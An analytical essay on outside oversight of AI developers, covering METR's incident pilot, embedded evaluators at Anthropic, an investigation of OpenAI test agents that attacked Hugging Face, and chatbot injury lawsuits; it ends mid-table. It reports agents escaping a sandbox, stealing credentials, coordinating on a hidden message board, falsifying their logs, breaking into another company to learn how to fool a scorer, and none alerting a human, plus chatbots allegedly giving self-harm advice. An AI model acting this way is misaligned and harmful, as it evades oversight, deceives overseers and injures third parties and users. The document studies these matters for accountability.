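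The report's conclusions are about risk, not actual harm. The incident records describe what agents did, some during METR's own tests, and neither scale measures damage. An agent that broke out of a sandbox and destroyed a customer's files could get the same overreach score as one that broke out and did nothing else.

The total of 44 depends on how thoroughly each company checks and how much it reports, so it isn't a rate. If one company checks all of its agents' work and reports 20 incidents, while another checks a tenth and reports 5, the second probably has the worse problem. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

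METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. It let companies redact any non-public information about themselves from the published text, and it disclosed redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

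Companies could also withdraw without any announcement until they approved the release of their non-public information. If one company in four had a serious problem, half of those companies withdrew when assessors found it, and no others withdrew, only one in seven of the remaining companies would have a serious problem (0.125/0.875). Readers could not correct for this, because they would not know how many companies had started. The effect was probably small in the pilot, since four of the largest developers were still in it at the end, but a permanent system that allowed unannounced withdrawal would attract companies that planned to use that option.

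### Government testing before release

In the UK and the US, government testers have also relied on companies for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Apollo Research (2026) still described pre-release access for outside evaluators as something several companies provided voluntarily. CAISI does not need permission when a developer publishes a model's weights, so in 2025 it could test downloaded copies of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

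UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says testers need enough time before release to evaluate a model, check their results and report to the company. The institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model the company will deploy. How similar a proxy has to be is an open scientific question. Testing a proxy gives assessors more time, but the company may release something different from what they tested, a problem METR also faced with GPT-4.

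Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with a cap on its use. If a connection handles 1,000 queries an hour and five testers share it equally, each can send 19,200 queries in four days, which by the 3/p rule is enough to find a fault that occurs about once in 6,400 replies. Three weeks would allow each tester about 100,000 queries, enough to find a fault that occurs about once in 33,600 replies. These limits constrain tests of agents more, because a single attempt at a long task can use hundreds of queries.

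The amount published about these assessments has varied. The British and American AI safety institutes issued joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, covering skills relevant to biology, hacking and software development. Governments may have good reasons to withhold some results, such as those about biological weapons. They also need to keep some information from the companies, so UK AISI wants guarantees that developers won't log the questions it asks their models.

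UK AISI describes an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. An evaluation done before release can't contain evidence of injury to customers, but it can help later investigators. If a chatbot's advice injures someone a year after release, a dated government report could show whether the company already knew that the model gave such advice. That is a reason to publish results even if they did not change the release decision.

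### The proposal for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every leading AI company give a team of embedded outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The proposal was the first step in a plan to slow AI development, which requires someone to confirm that companies are slowing down. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what its competitors did.

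Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Krywko reports that Amodei said outside evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

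Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Stephen Casper, who had argued for requiring outside assessment, and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts forecasts of AI catastrophe. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company.
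2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and level of access, can speak directly to the company's board, and accept redactions only for limited purposes, through a process with a time limit.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including private conversations with employees, except where this would expose sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

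These conditions are stricter than Amodei's. A time limit on the redaction process would keep a company from delaying an unwelcome report indefinitely. Amodei's category of "proprietary" information could cover almost anything a company has not published, while under the letter's conditions, a company could redact information only to protect intellectual property, privacy, customers' sensitive information, security and public safety. The term "intellectual property" still leaves a company considerable room to redact.

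### What Anthropic has put into practice

Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) sets out the terms. METR's team has company laptops and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

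Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and it has begun talks with other organisations. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

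Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers regard the models it evaluates. The open letter's first condition would rule Accenture out if it also does significant business with Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it has only six people at Anthropic and would need far more people to examine every risk. One evaluator may not be able to have both a billion dollars to spend and no commercial ties, which is an argument for having one of each kind.

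The fullest published result is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

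METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

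Access to a company's private assessments can reveal how well its public statements reflect them. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 was plausible. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made the estimate sound lower and more certain than it was. This evidence concerns a possible future danger, that AI will improve itself faster than people can make it safe, and doesn't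 show that anyone has come to harm.

Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could have suspected this but would have had little evidence for it. METR had a similar but smaller advantage over public readers in an earlier review. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report.

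Readers of the November assessment could not check METR's reasoning in the same way. METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is far better than omitting it silently. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and another expert can't choose between them from a list of topics.

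In this case Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than under the terms it announced in October. The narrower categories in those terms may not have changed the outcome much if they include details of how Anthropic builds its models. A rule against removing unfavourable findings protects the evaluator's verdict, but the company can still remove the evidence for it. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is more independent, but critics dispute that independence.

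### Objections to embedding

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and a badge at a company and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

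*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts such employees. The paper argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic. METR had also admitted that its relationships with companies affected its judgement calls in the spring pilot, before Anthropic gave METR's team desks. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism even if its staff have no friends at the company, and researchers have measured this problem in other industries.

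METR published a finding that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning threshold, and it disclosed the redactions at the top of its report. An evaluator thoroughly captured by the company would be unlikely to do either. These disclosures rule out only the crudest form of capture, because outsiders cannot know what a more hostile team would have written from the same evidence. Giving several evaluators access would help, especially if one of them worked from its own offices and had no friends at the company.

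Chiodo also says that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none. This makes the first problem harder, because the conversations that help an evaluator learn which documents matter also create friendships. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR, but METR held only about 15 interviews in eleven weeks. The candid one-on-one conversations that the open letter calls for would probably be more useful than access to another database. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

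Chiodo and Edwards both object to the redaction right. Chiodo says that a company that reserves it in its first proposal has already failed on safety, while Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could help other developers, which fits her prediction. But someone worried about safety might give the same reason, because faster competitors would make the slowdown Amodei wants harder to achieve. Commercial and safety motives lead to the same redactions here, so we can't infer the motive from the stated reason. A third party with clearance to read the full text could at least judge whether each redaction fell within the agreed categories.

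Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. In accounting, readers can rely on an auditor's signature because they know roughly which rules the auditor applied. In AI, experts are still working out the rules and need to see the evidence to do it, which makes redaction more harmful than in a mature field.

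A further dispute is over how much power outside evaluators have. Writing in the journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. SE Gyges answers no to a similar question, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly meets this objection by including embedded evaluators among five elements of proposed legislation. Until such a law exists, an evaluator can inform the public but can't compel the company to act. Similar voluntary steps by other companies include OpenAI's agreements with four assessors and the pledges in the White House accord.

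None of these arrangements is designed mainly to find injured users. METR's published work from inside companies concerns autonomous agents and the pace of research, and the terms of access protect customers' data. To find out whether a chatbot's dangerous advice had hurt anyone, an evaluator would need conversations and complaints, which the open letter's fifth condition allows a company to withhold. The signatories also want evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm. To meet both aims, a company would have to protect users' privacy during the search. It could, for example, remove names and let evaluators search the records on its own computers, then ask selected users for permission to follow up. That would take more work than lending out laptops, but without it an evaluator might not find out whether the company's products had injured anyone.

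## The independent investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody disputes this harm, but at first outsiders could not tell which model had caused it or why. The answers depended on which records each party could see.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had meant to cut each agent off from the internet and the other agents. They got out through an unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

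According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the loss of customer content was confined to five datasets, all apparently connected with security tests. The company also had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. This is demonstrated harm to an identifiable victim, although no published account reports an injury to a person.

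### What each company could learn alone

Hugging Face's records proved the break-in but did not identify who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to autonomous agents but leaves open whether they ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on a freely downloadable one.

OpenAI had the agents' records but had not noticed the harm. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When OpenAI passed the credentials on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. The matching credentials and other shared traces connected the two cases, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that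 it was responsible.

Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base. It inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23 pages with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own account that week. But OpenAI's bullet points named the package service that the agents had exploited, which Hugging Face's report had not.

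### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the seven questions they could address:

1. which models took part, and whether OpenAI was using them or only testing them
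2. what instructions the agents had
3. what the agents did, and in what order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they took steps to hide their actions
6. whether they worked together
7. whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records came from 7 July onwards. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had handled the incident.

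Within those limits, the investigators had far more access than an outsider could get. They read the agents' raw chains of thought and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request further records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they query the unreleased research model that powered about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had encrypted the model and said its own researchers had no access either. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

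### What the later visits corrected

The original plan was for a single visit of about two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and their findings changed each time.

| Visit | Main records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 285; the full message board only late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts, with more time to analyse them and the message board | What kinds of messages the agents sent and how they reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
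| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | How the joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records |

The investigators showed that the 285 transcripts were incomplete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these. Because the sample was so small, the true share of traceable attack messages could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent, but even at 48 percent, most of the activity would be missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent.

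OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It had earlier declined to assemble a broader set because that would take much longer. After its own check confirmed the gap, it supplied the test transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. With one miss in 100, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95 percent, so the new set was close to complete for the main board. But many transcripts were missing short stretches, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board.

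Auditors can use this check wherever two sets of records should match. An auditor of a companion app could sample 100 user complaints and see whether the logs the company supplied include the conversation behind each one.

On the third visit, the investigators also found that the transcripts were not entirely reliable, which a report based on the first two visits would have left out. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, agents had made the record show a false result or a command different from the one they ran. An earlier search for deception had missed these cases. All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

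A smaller correction shows how easily outsiders can misread such material. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of some project, but it was the name of an agent. That agent usually issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board when it was active.

### Why the agents attacked

About 1,200 agents found the message board that agents had improvised inside the package service, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that the task is impossible as instructed for 30 to 40 percent of its target programs, because the flaw the agent has to use doesn't give it enough control.

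Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They did not use this method because a research paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have earned full marks without involving Hugging Face.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels closely. Many agents had both motives, so Hugging Face's inference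 was partly right. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the test's solutions would not have deterred an agent that already had the answer and wanted to hide how it got it.

The chains of thought also showed that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Hugging Face could not have learned this from a log of commands, which doesn't record actions that an agent considers but decides not to take.

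### Weaknesses in the evidence

The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked selected passages by hand, because the 1,300 transcripts were too long for any one person to read. If the transcripts averaged 1.5 million words, which is plausible because many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours, or 65 working years.

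The AI agents analyzing the transcripts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive.

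The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They could have tested for bias by repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own computers after the safeguards in Anthropic's models blocked much of its work. The METR team had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. Running an open model inside OpenAI would have avoided both the filters and the risk of sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

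OpenAI's control over publication created another weakness. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the rest appear as paraphrases. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

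The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR had made a similar admission about its cross-company report in the spring.

### What only OpenAI reported

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI missed the danger comes from OpenAI itself. Its agents began leaving one another notes in the package service in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic knocked out the package service on 4 July, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed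 its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents built their new message board the following day.

A company's admissions against its own interest are fairly credible, but they don't reveal what it left out. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, so CrowdStrike was a contractor and not a third party in the strict sense. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of its investigation did not cover confirming OpenAI's claims or examining the events of 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

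The two reports came out together on 26 August, and readers can compare them where they overlap. On 10 July, for example, an agent found credentials for Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI puts the number at 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Both could be right if most of the 14 were unusable, but OpenAI says the agent confirmed that the accounts had permission to write to the site. The difference doesn't affect the main story, but it does suggest that neither report simply copied the other.

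Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The METR report partly fills this gap, stating that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the task, though the exact wording would let others judge.

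Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. The answer would probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew and intended before the attack. An investigation that covers only the agents' behaviour can provide little evidence of that.

### Whether the terms were good enough

Critics called the investigation too small and its scope far too narrow. They objected that it left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems, that the investigators couldn't experiment on the main model, and that a participant in the attack had analysed the evidence. Some said the report wasn't independent because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite METR next time. METR, by contrast, told Forlini that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents".

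The record gives some support to METR. OpenAI checked its first set of transcripts, confirmed that it was badly incomplete, and then supplied a much better one. A company intent on hiding what its agents had done could have ended the arrangement after the first visit. The published findings are also embarrassing for OpenAI, because they show that hundreds of agents attacked another company and none warned a human.

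But these points concern openness about the agents, and the critics are right that the terms protected OpenAI from independent judgement of its own decisions, such as letting the test continue in June. OpenAI disclosed that decision voluntarily, and another company might not. It therefore seems fair to call the investigation an independent study of the agents' behaviour, but not an independent inquiry into the incident.

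One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the agents' cooperation had begun before the main period they were studying. Withdrawing would have drawn attention to the restrictions, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, and without most of the evidence on motive. Threatening to withdraw might have been more useful, because OpenAI had already announced that METR would assess the incident and would have had to explain METR's departure.

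### Looking for root causes

METR had asked for much more just before the investigation began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what the agents did and why, including whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's planned remedies would address those causes.

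METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. It also wants ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, the METR team got interviews and nearly complete transcripts, which were enough for a good account of what happened but not of its origins.

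With the missing access, investigators could have tested some of the explanations. Forlini reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent. A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as an easier one, which fits the idea that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. But agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer and so had more time to find the board. An investigator with access to the model could give some agents impossible tasks and others solvable ones, allow both groups the same amount of time, and count how many in each try to cheat.

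Training is another possible cause. OpenAI says the main model trained while earlier agents had an improvised message board and unintended internet access. It also says it trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. If the model learned from this experience to look for other agents, a copy trained without it should do so less often. Retraining a large model is expensive, but OpenAI could start with a smaller one. Without such tests, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks and still have a model that seeks out hidden channels whenever it gets stuck.

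Critics of the investigation's terms want AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. The board can compel companies to produce evidence. It accepts technical help from an aircraft's manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best, but writes the conclusions itself. OpenAI's researchers gave the METR team similar help, but OpenAI also chose the dates under study and could redact the report.

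AI companies would also have to build an equivalent of the flight recorder, which keeps a record of a flight that doesn't depend on the pilots' accounts. Investigators of AI agents need logs that the agents cannot alter, and in this case some agents had learned to falsify theirs. Records held by another company, such as Hugging Face, can be used to check only the actions that reached that company's systems.

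Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents because the same faults often cause both. The alert of 27 June was a near miss, since agents were already misusing the package service but no other company is known to have suffered serious damage. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems fourteen days later. If an outside body had received a report of the alert, it could have used those two weeks to ask OpenAI why the tests were still running, though it might not have stopped them.

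## Lawsuits, incident reports and usage data as evidence of injury

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the logs of the attack also recorded much of the damage. When a chatbot conversation ends in an injury, no single record covers both. The conversation is stored on the company's servers and perhaps the user's phone, while the injury is recorded, if anywhere, in a hospital's files or a coroner's report. Nobody routinely compares the two sets of records. Most of what the public knows about these injuries comes from families who found the conversations and sued.

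### From conversations to injuries

To estimate how many people a chatbot's dangerous replies injure, an investigator needs to know how many conversations occur, how often the model answers harmfully, and how often such an answer leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened:

injuries = N × h × (r₁ − r₀)

N is the number of conversations with people at risk, and h is the share of those conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer. Among users who receive a harmful answer, r₁ is the share who come to harm, and r₀ is the share who would have come to harm without it.

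Take again the invented chatbot, this time with figures for what happens to its users.

| Figure | Invented value | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with people in distress (N) | 100,000 a month | The company, in its logs |
| Share with dangerous advice (h) | 1.2 percent | The company; outside testers can estimate it |
| Users who come to harm after the advice (r₁) | 2 percent | Hospitals, coroners and courts, if someone links their records to the conversations |
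| Users who would have come to harm anyway (r₀) | 1.5 percent | Nobody; health researchers can estimate it from similar people |

The chatbot gives dangerous advice 1,200 times a month, and 24 of the people who receive it come to harm. Eighteen of them would have been harmed anyway, so the advice causes six injuries. A journalist who found all 24 cases and blamed the chatbot for each would overstate its effect fourfold. The rate of harm without the advice, r₀, matters most, because an auditor who knew the other three figures exactly but knew nothing about r₀ could say only that the advice caused between zero and 24 injuries.

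To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 1.5 percent at the usual level of significance, researchers would have to follow about 6,200 people who had received dangerous advice, or five months' worth, along with a much larger comparison group. They could still be misled if the chatbot fails most often in the longest and most desperate conversations, because the people having them were already at greater risk.

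Tracking only the total number of injuries would not work. The other 98,800 users suffer 1,482 injuries a month, for a total of 1,506. If the company stopped every dangerous reply, the total would fall by six, but chance alone would move it by about 39 (√1,506) in a typical month.

The formula also leaves out any good the chatbot does. If each of the other 98,800 conversations lowered the user's risk by 0.01 percentage points, compared with having no chatbot, the product would prevent about ten injuries a month and cause six. That would be a strong argument against banning it, but not against making the company fix the replies. The formula also treats each conversation separately, but harm may build up over months in which no single reply looks very dangerous. Many of the lawsuits are about this kind of harm.

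### What the lawsuits have brought out

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. She alleged that its chatbots drew her 14-year-old son into a harmful, sexualised relationship and contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused his death.

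In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Settling may have been best for the families, but it meant that no court tested the evidence. Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, as *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October. In the US, bankruptcy normally halts remaining lawsuits against a company.

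Chatbot conversations are central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine found their 16-year-old son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice and discouraged him from confiding in his family. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

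OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that the family's excerpts needed more context. Both sides' numbers could be right, since a reply that offers a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Someone with the full transcripts could count how many of the 1,275 mentions of suicide discouraged him and check whether the replies got worse over time. Outside researchers can't do this because OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

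Logs like these contain evidence that outside tests have not produced. The testers who posed as teenagers talked to ChatGPT for up to an hour at a time on most of their accounts, while Adam Raine used it for months. Length probably matters. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its systems had sometimes misbehaved in sensitive situations and put long conversations first among the things it was working to improve. Testers also see only the reply, so they can't tell whether the company's software detected the danger. If the Raines are right about the 377 flags, OpenAI failed to act on a warning, which is a different fault from failing to detect the danger.

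The Raines could start with the chats as evidence because they had the phone. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and himself. The estate says that OpenAI declined to hand over his full chat history, so the estate had to rely partly on videos of the chats that he had posted online.

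Some alleged injuries should be easier to trace to a chatbot's reply than others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. If the schedule is in her logs, a doctor could compare it with her prescriptions, the doses she took and the cause of death. It is harder to know how a mental illness would have developed without the chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes such a case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt.

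Lawsuits can also provide evidence about products that outsiders have trouble testing. A North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school-issued laptop, led her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. An auditor would probably need an account from the school to test that version.

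Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are now pending, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California has coordinated many of the cases in a single proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Coordination may improve the evidence, because lawyers who obtain records about many users can look for patterns that one family's logs would not show.

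No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom in November who did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Even a series of verdicts for the families would not show how common such injuries are. People sue when the harm is severe and the logs look damaging to the company, and most people who are harmed never consult a lawyer. Dozens of suits against a product with hundreds of millions of users could reflect dozens of injuries or many thousands.

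### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The company does have the data to estimate the first two figures in the chain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the share of weekly users whose conversations show possible signs of a crisis. The last column shows those shares multiplied by the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced earlier that month.

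| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
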